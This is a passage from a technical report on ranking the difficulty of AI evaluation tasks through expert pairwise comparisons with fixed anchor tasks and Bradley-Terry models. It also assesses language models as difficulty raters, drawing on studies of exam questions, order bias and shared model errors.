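The table shows the estimates for one new task over three comparisons. They come from the Bradley-Terry model, with Newman's two fictitious comparisons added to keep the early estimates finite.

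| Comparison | Anchor's value | Expert's answer | New estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | New task is harder | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.7 | New task is harder | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.3 | New task is easier | 0.82 |

To decide when to stop, the software calculates a reliability for each new task, equal to 1 − (standard error)²/(variance of the anchors' values). If the anchors have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, a reliability of 0.70 requires a standard error of 0.82, which takes at least six comparisons. A reliability of 0.90 requires a standard error of 0.47 and at least 18 comparisons.

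### Why fixed values prevent stretching

Other adaptive methods can inflate SSR because they pair lucky tasks with other lucky tasks, which hides the error. Comparing tasks with fixed anchors reveals it. If an average task reaches an estimate of 1.6 by luck, it is next compared with an anchor whose value really is about 1.6. The task will win only about one in six of these comparisons, so its estimate soon falls.

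The idea comes from computerised adaptive testing, in which a program chooses each exam question based on a student's earlier answers. Exam boards determine the difficulty of those questions beforehand by trying them on hundreds of students. Bramley suggested doing the same for comparisons.

### Two tests of the procedure

In their first study, Verhavert and colleagues had fifteen examiners compare 160 essays from an International Baccalaureate economics exam. The examiners made 2,400 comparisons, about 30 per essay, and the resulting ranking had an SSR of 0.91. The researchers then removed 20 essays, spread evenly through the ranking, and had ten of the same examiners place them again among the remaining 140.

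The examiners did this four times, each time fixing the values of the 140 reference essays using a different share of the original judgements. Placing all 20 essays took 200 comparisons when each essay had ten, and 76 to 105 when comparisons for each essay stopped at a reliability of 0.70.

| SSR of the reference set | Comparisons per essay behind it | Comparisons to place 20 essays at 0.70 | Spread of the placed essays |
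| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 8 | 76 | 3.26 logits |
| 0.70 | 10 | 78 | 3.40 logits |
| 0.80 | 13 | 95 | 2.92 logits |
| 0.91 | 30 | 105 | 2.27 logits |

The least reliable reference set seems to require the fewest comparisons. Verhavert and colleagues suggest that the examiners were tired by the last session, which used the most reliable set, or that its pairs were harder to judge. The stopping rule offers a simpler explanation, because it measures error relative to the spread of the reference set. Errors had widened the spread of the least reliable set to 2.75 logits, compared with 2.13 for the most reliable one. The rule therefore allowed a standard error of 1.51 logits with the least reliable set and 1.17 with the most reliable, so judging stopped sooner with the least reliable set.

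The last column shows that only the best reference set roughly reproduced the 20 essays' original spread of 2.15 logits. Fixed anchors stop new tasks from stretching the scale, but if the anchors' own values are stretched, the new tasks' values will be too. Accuracy improved with the reliability of the reference set up to an SSR of 0.80, which Verhavert and colleagues recommend as a minimum. They could not tell whether 0.91 is better, because every examiner worked through the four sets in the same order.

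This was a single, unreplicated trial. The examiners had already seen the essays, and the "correct" values came from a panel they had belonged to. New examiners might have placed the essays less accurately.

The second study simulated adding 20 new essays to a scale of 200 reference essays, repeated 1,000 times. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 took about 13 comparisons per new essay. Continuing to 20 reduced the typical error by only 0.11 logits, so Verhavert and colleagues recommend stopping at 0.90. After 20 comparisons, the average reliability of the new essays was 0.93 with anchors, which did not artificially widen the spread of scores, and 0.77 with random pairs. Random pairs reached only 0.88 after 37 comparisons.

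These conditions favoured anchors because the simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and the reference values were exactly right. The new essays also had a spread of 3.15 logits, so many of the random pairs matched essays of very different quality. In a battery with a spread of 1.5 logits, random pairs would do better.

### When anchors save judgements

Placing the 20 simulated essays with the anchor method took about 260 judgements. Comparing all 220 essays at random, 37 times each, took 4,070. But most of those 4,070 judgements measured the 200 essays whose positions the anchor method took as given, and the 260 doesn't include the judgements needed to build that first scale.

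When every task is new, anchors save few or no judgements. With a spread of 1.5 logits, a comparison between two random tasks gives an average of 0.146 units of information about each task, or 0.292 in total. A comparison with a perfectly matched anchor gives 0.25 units, all about the new task. Anchors are therefore useful for adding a few tasks to a finished scale, where comparing the old tasks again would provide little new information.

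Anchor tasks also reduce how much experts have to read. An expert who joins later and places five new tasks among seven anchors has 12 briefs to read, which takes an hour and a half at the pace of SaferAI's pilot. Reading the briefs for all 45 tasks in the enlarged battery would take more than five and a half hours.

### Seven anchors for a battery of 40

Anchors would look much more attractive for a new battery if experts never made mistakes. Suppose the evaluator picks seven anchor tasks that divide the other 33 into eight bands of about four. Experts compare every pair of anchors, which takes 21 judgements. They then compare each remaining task with the middle anchor, next with the middle anchor of the half it falls into, and finally with the anchor that separates the two remaining bands. These three comparisons place the task in one of the eight bands, so the 33 tasks take 99 judgements.

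The total is 120 judgements, or four hours at two minutes each. About 52 of the 780 pairs remain undecided, all within bands. Comparing those as well would bring the total to 172, close to the theoretical minimum of 160 for a complete ranking.

One wrong judgement can place a task far from its correct position. If an expert judges a task from the hardest band to be easier than the middle anchor, the software will compare it only with anchors from the easier half. The expert will judge it harder than both of those, and it will end up in the fourth band instead of the eighth, about 20 places too low. The later answers don't reveal the mistake, because a task that belonged in the fourth band would have received the same ones.

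Such mistakes are common if experts' answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. With a spread of 1.5 logits, experts would judge a typical task in the hardest band to be easier than the middle anchor 9% of the time. They would make mistakes much more often when comparing tasks of similar difficulty.

| Answers per question | Total judgements | Tasks in the right band | Right band or next to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
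| 1 | 120 | 29% | 65% |
| 3, taking the majority | 360 | 37% | 77% |

Asking three experts every question triples the judging time to 12 hours and still puts most tasks in the wrong band. Majority votes also waste information, because a vote of two to one counts as much as a unanimous one. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all nine answers about a task is better, because later answers can correct an early mistake. The reliability is then about 0.8 if the anchors' values are exact. Random pairs would reach the same reliability with about 240 judgements, so for a battery with no existing scale, the fixed designs described earlier require less judging and are easier to check.

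### Choosing anchors

An anchor near one end of the scale is a poor comparison for most tasks. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for rankings of AI models rather than tasks. Many benchmarks use one language model to judge every model's answers against those of a single anchor model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of 22 models as the anchor on 750 prompts and compared each resulting ranking with one based on all pairs of models.

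With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, with a Kendall correlation of 0.96. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with 0.82. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those results could not show which of the others was better. Even the most informative anchor failed to separate two models on 39% of prompts on average, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise avoiding a single anchor where possible.

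With several anchors, the software can choose one close to each new task, and the anchors don't need to be very close together. Forty tasks with a spread of 1.5 logits typically cover about 6.5 logits, so seven evenly spaced anchors are about 1.1 logits apart. A new task within that range is at most 0.55 logits from the nearest anchor, and a comparison at that distance provides 93% of the maximum information. If the goal is to divide the tasks into equal bands, the anchors should be closer together in the middle, where most tasks are. Verhavert and colleagues used 140 and 200 references but did not investigate how many are necessary.

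Anchor tasks should be chosen for clarity and typicality as well as for their position on the scale. In *A Two-Stage Method for Obtaining Reliable Teacher Assessments of Writing*, Humphry and Heldsinger (2020) had 23 teachers make 3,532 comparisons of 160 stories by children aged 5 to 12. They then chose 17 stories as anchors, about 0.85 logits apart, each a clear and typical example of writing at its level. For evaluation tasks, a good anchor would have a brief that nobody misreads and a difficulty that doesn't depend on one obscure trick. The original comparisons can help to rule out unsuitable tasks, such as those that produced many surprising judgements or that web specialists and cryptographers ranked differently.

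Humphry and Heldsinger also tested a faster way of using anchors. Forty-nine other teachers, in two groups, saw the 17 anchor stories in order and decided which one a new story most resembled, or which two it fell between. The average correlation between two teachers' scores was 0.84 in one group and 0.86 in the other, and each placement took about 7.4 minutes. At that speed, one expert could place 33 tasks in about four hours. But stories by five-year-olds and twelve-year-olds are easy to tell apart, so the correlations would probably be lower for a battery of similar exploits.

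Placing a task directly on the scale is a form of rating, so differences in severity between experts matter again. The harshest teacher in Humphry and Heldsinger's first group placed stories about 1.3 logits below the others' average. As with any rating, the experts therefore need to place some of the same tasks.

Where possible, the evaluator should choose anchors whose difficulty somebody has measured. *Comparing small sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut scores* (2020) cites evidence that results from fewer than ten test-takers can predict an exam question's difficulty better than expert judgement. When tasks take hours, having even a few professionals attempt seven anchors is expensive, but it costs far less than having them attempt all 40 tasks.

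### How errors in the anchors spread

An error in an anchor's value shifts every task that experts compare with it, by an amount that depends on how much of the task's information comes from that anchor. If an anchor is 1 logit too high and supplies half of a new task's information, the new task will be about half a logit too high. Tasks placed with the same anchors shift together, so their relative order may look correct even when the whole group is in the wrong place.

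If the anchors' errors are independent, the full squared error of a new task is:

squared error = 1/(total information) + sum of (each anchor's share of the information)² × (that anchor's standard error)²

Suppose a task has 18 comparisons, divided equally between two close anchors, and each anchor has a standard error of 0.53 logits, which is typical after 20 comparisons. The task's own comparisons contribute about 0.22 to the variance and the uncertainty in the anchors contributes 0.14, so the standard error is 0.60 logits, while the software reports 0.47. More comparisons with the same anchors reduce only the first contribution, so the standard error cannot fall below 0.37. Using more anchors, or measuring them more precisely, reduces the second.

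Anchors at the ends of the scale need the most attention because few other items are close to them. The supplement to Verhavert and colleagues' paper, *Adaptive Selection Algorithm for CJ*, lists the standard error of each reference essay. In the best set, the standard errors averaged 0.56 logits, but those of the four lowest essays were between 1.0 and 1.8. The hard end matters most for an AI evaluation, so the evaluator should make extra comparisons with the anchors there.

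Alternatively, the evaluator can refit the whole scale after each round of additions, so that new answers also improve the anchors' values. But refitting changes the published values of old tasks. It can also bring back the stretching that fixed values prevent, if the software chose the pairs adaptively.

### Turning an order into hours

Scale values in logits mean little to someone outside the exercise. An evaluator who knows how long people took to complete some of the anchors can use the scale to estimate times for the other tasks.

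*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) did this with scales built from AI systems' results. It estimated each task's difficulty from which systems had solved it, using item response theory, a family of models that predict success from the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty. For 170 of the tasks, it also had human completion times from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of completion time and explained 81% of its variance. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times the completion time.

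An evaluator can fit the same kind of line to anchors ranked by experts, but the factor of 2.26 won't apply, because a logit of expert disagreement is a different unit. Suppose people took 10 minutes for an anchor at −1.7 logits, an hour for one at 0 and six hours for one at 1.7. Time then increases sixfold over 1.7 logits, or about 2.9 times per logit, so a new task at 1 logit should take a little under three hours. If its standard error is half a logit, the 95% interval runs from one hour to eight, and scatter around the line would widen it further.

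That scatter can be large. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) repeated the exercise on 1,676 tasks with known human times. For tasks left out of the fit, the rank correlation between predicted and actual times was only 0.42. METR's tasks range from single steps on a computer to AI research problems, which makes a strong relationship easier to find. In a battery with only hard tasks, a few timed anchors may give little more than the right order of magnitude.

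### Linking two batteries

Anchors can also put two separately ranked batteries on one scale. Each task that the batteries share has a value on both scales, and the evaluator shifts one scale by the average difference between those values. If five shared tasks average 0.4 logits on one scale and −0.6 on the other, the evaluator adds 1 logit to every value on the second. If every value has a standard error of 0.5 logits, the shift has a standard error of 0.32 logits with five shared tasks and 0.22 with ten.

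The scales may also have different widths, since inconsistent experts produce a narrower scale. To check, the evaluator plots the shared tasks' values on one scale against their values on the other. If the points follow a line steeper or shallower than 45 degrees, one scale also needs stretching. If they don't follow a line, the two panels probably judged different kinds of difficulty, and no shift will make the scales comparable.

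Cybench and BountyBench have no tasks in common, so experts would have to compare tasks across the two. Humphry and Bredemeyer (2022), in *Pairwise comparison scale extension using core linking sets*, had the same problem with 162 texts by primary-school pupils and 111 by secondary-school pupils. Most secondary texts were better than most primary ones, so the better text in a random pair would often be obvious. They therefore took the 82 best primary texts and the 32 weakest secondary texts, and had four experienced judges compare all 2,624 pairs of one primary and one secondary text.

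In a simulation of the same exercise, nearly a third of the random pairs did not help link the scales, because they involved secondary texts that won or lost every comparison with a primary one. The estimated gap between the two groups also varied 2.25 times as much from run to run with random pairs as with the selected texts. Humphry and Bredemeyer note that selecting texts helps little when the two sets already overlap widely. In the real exercise, they estimated the 32 secondary texts' values once from comparisons with primary texts and once from comparisons with other secondary texts. The two estimates correlated at 0.75, slightly below the 0.8 they considered ideal.

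*Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales* (Benton, 2021) describes a way to link exams without fitting a new Bradley-Terry scale. Every script already has a mark, so judgements are only needed to find which marks on one exam correspond to which marks on the other. An evaluator could link two ranked batteries of tasks in the same way, by finding the difference in scale values at which experts are equally likely to choose either task. This takes fewer judgements than measuring every task again, but any errors in the two original scales remain.

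### The best-worst method

Decision analysts also use reference items. *Best-worst multi-criteria decision-making method* (Rezaei, 2015) introduced the best-worst method, in which one person picks the best and the worst item and compares each of them with all the others. The method is unrelated to best-worst scaling.

In a battery of n tasks, the two reference items would be the hardest and easiest tasks. Experts would compare each of these with the other n − 2 tasks, and the two with each other, for a total of 2n − 3 comparisons. A battery of 40 tasks would need 77 comparisons, about a tenth of the 780 possible pairs.

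Each answer is a ratio on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely different), so it contains more information than a choice between two tasks. If an expert says that the hardest task is twice as hard as task J, and that J is four times as hard as the easiest, the hardest should be eight times as hard as the easiest. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so a program finds the weights whose ratios come closest to the stated ones by minimizing the largest discrepancy.

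Experts may not be able to give meaningful ratios, though. An exploit can take five times as many hours as another, but "five times as difficult" has no clear meaning in general. The scale also stops at 9, while the longest first solve time in Cybench is several hundred times the shortest. The method assumes that people compare no more than nine items, far fewer than 40.

*Better decisions with less cognitive load* (Corrente, Greco and Rezaei, 2024) adapts the best-worst method for longer lists. The expert first gives every item a quick rating, then applies the best-worst method to only a few reference items, and a program interpolates the other values. For n items and r references, this takes n + 2r − 3 judgements, or 51 for 40 tasks and seven references. Corrente and colleagues choose references that include the lowest-rated and highest-rated items and make the smallest gap between any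 two references as large as possible. They also never choose three items in a row from the rated list.

They tested both versions on students who estimated the relative areas of ten European countries. Each version took 17 judgements, but the average squared error was 25 for the adapted method and 52 for the original. In Corrente and colleagues' worked example, the adapted method gives Spain 10.7 times the area of Slovenia, but the true ratio is 25. With either version, one expert could quickly draft an order, which the evaluator could use to choose anchors. Neither version models how often experts err, so pairwise comparisons remain the better basis for the final scale.

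### Anchors that age

An anchor's difficulty can change after the evaluator has fixed its value. A new tool may automate the slow part of an exploit, or somebody may publish a full solution. A published solution can also enter the training data of AI systems, which makes the task easier for those systems even if it stays just as hard for people who haven't read the solution.

If an anchor has become 2 logits easier but keeps its old value, experts will judge new tasks harder than the anchor more often than expected from that value, and the software will place the new tasks too high. A task that gets half its information from this anchor would be about 1 logit too high.

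Repeating the comparisons between anchors periodically can reveal such changes. An expert needs about 42 minutes to compare all 21 pairs of seven anchors. If ten experts compare a suspect anchor with its two neighbours, their 20 answers give its value with a standard error of about 0.5 logits, which is enough to detect a drop of 2 logits but not one of 0.5. The experts' briefs need to mention the new tool or solution, or the experts will judge the task as it used to be.

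Comparisons cannot detect a change that affects all the anchors equally. If AI coding assistants halve the time people need for every task, the order stays the same but the conversion from logits to hours becomes wrong. Detecting this requires timing people again on some of the anchors, so each recorded time needs a date and a list of the tools people were allowed to use.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues give another reason to update anchors: the best anchor for ranking models moves up as the models improve. A battery that gains harder tasks every year likewise needs new anchors at the hard end. The evaluator should introduce a replacement while most old anchors are still sound, and have experts compare it with several of them. Verhavert and colleagues leave open how best to maintain a reference set over time.

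## Language models as additional raters

A language model can compare all 780 pairs of tasks in a 40-task battery in both orders, 1,560 questions in total, without taking up any expert's time. An evaluator can use the model's answers in place of experts' answers, use them as a rough first ranking to choose which pairs experts should judge, or correct them with a small sample of expert judgements. The model needs to be right only for the first use, since the other two require only that its answers be correlated with the experts'.

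### SaferAI's automatic ranking

SaferAI came close to replacing experts when it ranked BountyBench. Murray and colleagues made four lists with a language model:

1. The model gives each task a difficulty score.
2. It estimates how long a person would need to solve each task.
3. It picks the easiest task from the full set, then the easiest of those that remain, until it has ranked them all.
4. It does the same from the other end, always picking the hardest.

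The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues lists only three of these, leaving out the time estimate. It adds that the model scores each task separately, on a scale such as 0 to 100, after seeing examples of easy and hard tasks.

A Borda count then combines the four lists by adding up the points each task gets for its place in each. For 40 tasks, the procedure takes 158 answers: 40 scores, 40 time estimates, and 39 choices for each of the two lists built by removal. If the model overlooks an easy task in one round of removal, it can still pick that task in the next, so most oversights shift a task by only a few places, but a task picked much too early keeps its place in that list.

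As a check, one cybersecurity expert ranked a subset of the tasks, and Murray and colleagues compared the two rankings, but their account of the check gives no correlation. The methodology paper reports a "high correlation" with experts' rankings, also without a figure. The measure it names, Kendall's W, is about 0.5 even for two unrelated rankings. The same paper says that a model's estimates of first solve times, made from Cybench task descriptions, captured some of the real differences in difficulty, but it leaves the figures to a separate report.

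All four lists also depend on a model reading the same descriptions. Combining the lists averages out one-off errors, but a model that misinterprets an exploit will probably misplace it in all four.

### Tests against known difficulty

Exam questions allow a stricter test, because exam boards know how many candidates answered each one correctly. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) traces the comparison between judging questions in pairs and scoring them separately to a 2024 study by Raina and Gales. In that study, ChatGPT-3.5 ranked 658 reading questions by difficulty, and its ranking had a rank correlation with the real difficulty order of 0.404 when it compared pairs and 0.183 when it scored each question separately.

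*Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller comparison on primary-school mathematics. It used 60 questions from each of six areas, such as subtraction and word problems, with difficulties calculated from Dutch pupils' answers on a learning website. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 235B either estimated the share of pupils who would get each question right or compared all 1,770 pairs of questions in an area. The average correlation with the calculated difficulties was 0.730 for the pairwise comparisons and 0.486 for the estimates. The pairwise correlation was 0.845 for subtraction but only 0.617 for word problems.

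Much of that gap may come from ties. The models gave their estimates to one decimal place, so 60 questions had to share at most 11 values. When Kolesnikova and colleagues averaged the possible answers, weighted by the model's probability for each, the correlation rose to 0.625. Adding two example questions with known difficulty raised it to 0.672. Neither change improved pairwise comparisons much. An evaluator with a couple of timed tasks and access to a model's probabilities could therefore get most of the benefit of 1,770 pairwise comparisons from 60 individual estimates.

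Medical exams have proved much harder to judge. Xiong and colleagues tested six open-weight models on questions from the American licensing exams for doctors (USMLE) and physician assistants (PANCE). Each question appeared in at least 40 pairs. The table shows the results for the best of the six, Google's Gemma 4 31B, next to those from the other studies.

| Questions | Correlation from pairs | Correlation from scores |
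| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading (Raina and Gales) | 0.404 | 0.183 |
| Primary mathematics (Kolesnikova and colleagues) | 0.730 | 0.486 |
| USMLE (Xiong and colleagues) | 0.424 | 0.349 |
| PANCE (Xiong and colleagues) | 0.439 | 0.411 |

Gemma 4 reached 0.412 on the USMLE with ten comparisons per question, and more comparisons added little. The older Gemma 3 was a poor judge, and increasing its comparisons from five to 40 per question left it at about 0.06 on the PANCE. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, reached 0.443 and 0.488 on held-out questions from the two exams with a single score per question.

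For a battery of 40 tasks, a rank correlation of 0.44 means about 270 pairs are in the wrong order, and a correlation of 0.73 would mean about 180. Guessing would give 390, and an expert scale with a reliability of 0.8 would give 115. Models may do better on a battery whose tasks take anything from minutes to days. Medical exam questions are an unusually severe test because their writers follow guidelines for removing wordiness and accidental clues, so easy and hard questions look much alike.

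The most favourable published result needs some discounting. In *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025) present a method called LLM compare, in which a model judges pairs and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the answers into a scale. They used OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets:

- 34 mathematics questions from an Indian university entrance exam, with all 561 pairs;
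- 787 English reading questions, with 66 comparisons each;
- 1,876 olympiad-level algebra problems, with 36 comparisons each.

On the algebra problems, the scale had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with what the paper calls human labels. Some of those labels are experts' ratings of whole competitions. GPT-4o assigned the difficulty of unrated competitions, using the rated ones as examples, so part of the correlation is between one language model and another. The method separated extremes well. The average for 50 of the easiest problems and the average for 50 of the hardest were 2.6 standard deviations apart with o3 and 3.1 with Gemini.

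Ballon and colleagues also reversed 10% of the answers at random, which lowered the correlation with the original scale by less than 6%. But random mistakes average out, as they do with experts, so we can learn little from this test about mistakes that a model repeats on a certain kind of task.

Programming problems are closer to most AI evaluation tasks. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, asked GPT-4o to label 1,825 problems from the practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. It was right 37.75% of the time, while a conventional statistical model trained on features of the problems was right 86% of the time. GPT-4o is now old, and it labelled the problems without comparing them, so a current model judging pairs would probably do better, though how much better is unknown.

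Giving the model a detailed marking guide doesn't reliably help. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), Xiong, Walker and Jiang gave Claude Opus 5 several hundred medical questions with their real difficulties and had it write a guide to what makes them hard. Twelve models then scored new questions with and without the guide. With the guide, the models used more of the scale, and Opus 5 sorted questions into five difficulty bands more accurately. But the rank correlations of all five commercial models fell on both exams, though Opus 5's fell only from 0.443 to 0.436 on the USMLE.

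### Order effects

Models often change their answer when the same two tasks appear in the opposite order. Xiong and colleagues tested six models and found that this happened for 14% to 31% of pairs, depending on the model and the exam. Most models changed their answers more often when they were given the marking guide. Gemma 3, for instance, did so for 18% of PANCE pairs without the guide and 31% with it.

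The remedy for order bias is to ask the model about each pair twice, once in each order. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of models judging the quality of texts, averages the probabilities from the two orders. If a model gives task A an 80% chance of being harder when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the evaluator records 60%. If the model gives answers without probabilities and the two answers contradict each other, each task gets half a win. Showing each pair once in random order takes half as many queries, but it only turns the bias into noise. For SaferAI's removal lists, the equivalent precaution is to shuffle the remaining tasks before every choice.

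The medical results don't support the idea that two tasks are close in difficulty when a model contradicts itself after their order is swapped. Most models became more accurate as the real gap in difficulty grew, but not more consistent. Consistent answers weren't necessarily accurate either. Gemma 3 gave the same answer in both orders for 82% of PANCE pairs, and was right about 53% of the time.

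### Errors that models share

If models made independent mistakes, an evaluator could make up for their weakness by using many of them. Let r be each model's correlation with the true order and c the correlation between any two models. The average of m models then has this correlation with the true order:

correlation of the average = r × √(m / (1 + (m − 1)c))

Suppose ten models' ratings each have a correlation of 0.45 with the truth. If their errors are independent, their ratings correlate with each other only because each correlates with the truth. The correlation between any two models, c, is then 0.45², or about 0.2, and the average of the ten has a correlation of 0.85 with the truth. If c is 0.8, the average's correlation with the truth is 0.50, and a thousand more models would raise it by less than 0.01.

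The evidence suggests that real models are closer to the second case. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, rate the difficulty of questions from the USMLE, an English reading test and two parts of the SAT. The correlation between the models' ratings and the questions' difficulty for humans averaged only 0.28. The stronger models agreed with each other more than with the human results. Newer models were not reliably better, as GPT-5 averaged 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44.

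Li and colleagues then averaged the ratings of the best models, adding one at a time. On SAT mathematics, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.66 with 14 models, then fell as more were added. On the medical questions, adding weaker models lowered the correlation from the start. Adding models is therefore worth trying only if they are all good, and even then the gain is modest.

The same pattern could also explain why Ballon and colleagues got almost the same scales from o3 and Gemini. They take this as evidence that the method doesn't depend on the model, but two models that shared the same misconceptions would also produce matching scales.

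Weighting the models by reliability doesn't correct mistakes that most of them share. Qian and colleagues estimate a sensitivity for each judge, much as Xu and colleagues do, and found that this beat simple averaging in their tests on texts. But such weights reflect agreement, so when most models make the same mistake, those models gain weight. Detecting such a mistake requires outside evidence, such as experts' answers.

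### Tasks that the model finds easy

One likely source of shared errors is that models can easily answer many questions that people find hard. Li and colleagues found that, of the USMLE questions in the hardest third for people, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models they tested. The effect also appears in difficulty ratings. Xiong and colleagues asked for difficulty as a percentile, which should average about 50, but the ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 19 on the USMLE and 12 on the PANCE.

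Models' ratings distort the order of questions because models and people find different questions easy. Underrating the difficulty of every question equally would not change the order. One PANCE question asks which condition in a patient's history rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body, and a candidate who never learned that rule can't work it out from the case. A model that has memorised the rule finds the question easy. A capture-the-flag task with a published solution could mislead a model in the same way.

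Telling models to answer as weak students has little effect. In tests by Li and colleagues, it typically changed the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging difficulty ratings across several such roles improved them, raising GPT-5's score from 0.34 to 0.47, but the researchers attributed the gain to averaging out noise rather than to successful imitation.

A model's difficulty ratings are also a poor guide to which questions it gets wrong. Li and colleagues took pairs of questions where a model had answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. On average, the model had rated the question it failed as harder in 56% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. To learn which tasks are hard for AI systems, an evaluator should run the systems on the tasks instead of relying on the systems' difficulty ratings.

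For risk, the only evidence is SaferAI's own comparison, in which Murray and colleagues repeated their expert study with language models playing cybersecurity professionals with different backgrounds. The models' probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often much lower. The gap in total risk widened as the tasks got harder. The models were also more certain than the humans, especially about the most capable AI systems. A model used alone would therefore be least reliable for the most dangerous tasks.

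### Choosing pairs for the experts

Even a mediocre ranking from a language model can help decide which pairs experts see, because comparisons between similar tasks carry more information. The gain depends on how well the model's scale correlates with the experts'. Suppose a battery has a spread of 1.5 logits and experts judge only pairs that the model rates equally. Each answer would carry about 8% more information than an answer about a random pair if the correlation were 0.45, and about 30% more if it were 0.8. The practical gain is smaller because real pairs are never perfectly matched and the design still has to link distant tasks.

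Unlike adaptive selection, this use of a model can't create the feedback that stretches the scale, because the model's order doesn't depend on the experts' answers.

### Correcting the model with a small expert sample

Experts can also judge a few pairs to measure how far the model is off. Statisticians call the general approach prediction-powered inference, and prediction-powered ranking applies it to an order. For each task the calculation is:

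corrected score = model's share of wins over all 39 pairs + (experts' share − model's share on the pairs that experts judged)

Suppose the model judges a task harder than 31 of the other 39, a share of 0.79. Experts judge ten of the 39 pairs, chosen at random, and rate the task harder in five. The model rated it harder in eight of the same ten. The correction is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which lowers the score to 0.49. On average, the corrected score equals the share experts would give if they judged all 39 pairs, however biased the model is.

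The correction also has error, because it is estimated from ten pairs. It saves expert effort only if the difference between the expert's answer and the model's varies less than the expert's answer alone. For a task in the middle of the scale, an expert's answer, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.25. If the model is unbiased for that task, the variance of the difference equals the share of pairs on which the two disagree, so the model has to agree with the expert on more than 75% of pairs.

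That condition is nearly impossible to meet when ranking a battery. With a spread of 1.5 logits, a model that always picked the task most experts would pick would match a single expert's answer on a middling task only 73% of the time, because experts' answers vary so much by chance. Giving the model's answers less weight prevents harm, but even if the model supplied the exact probability of every expert answer, the corrected score would be no more precise than a Bradley-Terry fit to the experts' answers alone, which already accounts for the strength of each opponent.

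An evaluator with 40 tasks can do better by correcting the whole scale at once:

1. The model judges all 780 pairs in both orders, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives each task a model value.
2. Ten experts make the 200 comparisons of the cyclic design, which give each task an expert value.
3. A straight line through the 40 points predicts the expert value from the model value.
4. Each task's final value is an average of its expert value and the line's prediction, each weighted by 1 divided by its squared error.

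If the model's scale correlates at 0.6 with the scale that unlimited expert answers would give, the line's predictions have a squared error of 1.5² × (1 − 0.6²) = 1.44 and so a weight of 1/1.44 = 0.69. An expert value based on ten comparisons has a weight of about 1.46. If the experts put a task at −0.2 and the line predicts 1.2, the final value is 0.25. The expert value counts about twice as much as the model's prediction here, and its share grows with each additional expert answer.

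Unlike the corrected score, this average pulls a task's score towards the model's rating even when that rating is wrong, but it reduces the typical error. By the planning rule for comparisons, the model replaces the same number of expert judgements whatever reliability the evaluator is aiming for.

| Correlation of the model's scale with the experts' | Expert judgements saved | Time saved at two minutes each | Still needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
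| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 0 | 0 | 243 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 30 min | 228 |
| 0.6 | 34 | 1.1 hours | 209 |
| 0.7 | 58 | 1.9 hours | 185 |
| 0.8 | 108 | 3.6 hours | 135 |

If language models' ratings correlate with measured difficulty as well as they do on medical exams, using them saves the panel half an hour in total, and every expert still has to read the briefs. A correlation of 0.8 would save nearly half the judging. A correlation of 0.9 would make experts unnecessary for a reliability of 0.8, but no study that measured difficulty on real candidates found a correlation near 0.9.

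The evaluator also has to find out which row applies. Noise in the experts' 200 answers lowers the observed correlation. Dividing that correlation by the square root of the expert scale's reliability corrects for this, so with a reliability of 0.77, an observed 0.53 implies a true 0.6. With only 40 tasks, the 95% interval around 0.6 runs from about 0.34 to 0.86, so the saving could be anywhere from 8 to more than 170 judgements. Cutting the expert sample in advance based on a correlation from someone else's exam questions would be rash.

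A single line can't correct an error that affects a whole subject. If the model underrates every cryptography task by a logit, the line passes between the cryptography tasks and the rest, and still places the cryptography tasks too low. Using a different line height for each subject fixes this, but requires estimating another number from the same 200 answers. Finally, the evaluator can check whether the combined scale predicts held-out expert answers better than the experts' scale alone. If it doesn't, the evaluator should leave out the model's values.

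## Whether the experts' order is the right order

Held-out answers can show whether a scale predicts experts' judgements, but not whether those judgements are right. SSR and split-half reliability, the two measures that Kinnear and colleagues compared, have the same limit, because a mistake shared by every expert does not lower either one.

Checking an order of difficulty requires somebody to attempt the tasks. Exam boards have results from thousands of candidates, so the best tests of expert judgement use exam questions.

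### Experts' predictions and pupils' results

Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, ran such a test on new mathematics papers for 16-year-olds in *A Comparison of Expected Difficulty, Actual Difficulty and Assessment of Problem Solving* (2015). 43 mathematics PhD students each made 1,000 comparisons between questions from a pool of about 2,150, choosing the one that was "more mathematically difficult to answer fully". Ofqual didn't show the students mark schemes, so that they would work through the questions. It dropped eight students who were hasty and inconsistent. The other 35 took about 19 seconds per comparison, and their answers had an SSR of 0.88 and a split-half reliability of 0.74.

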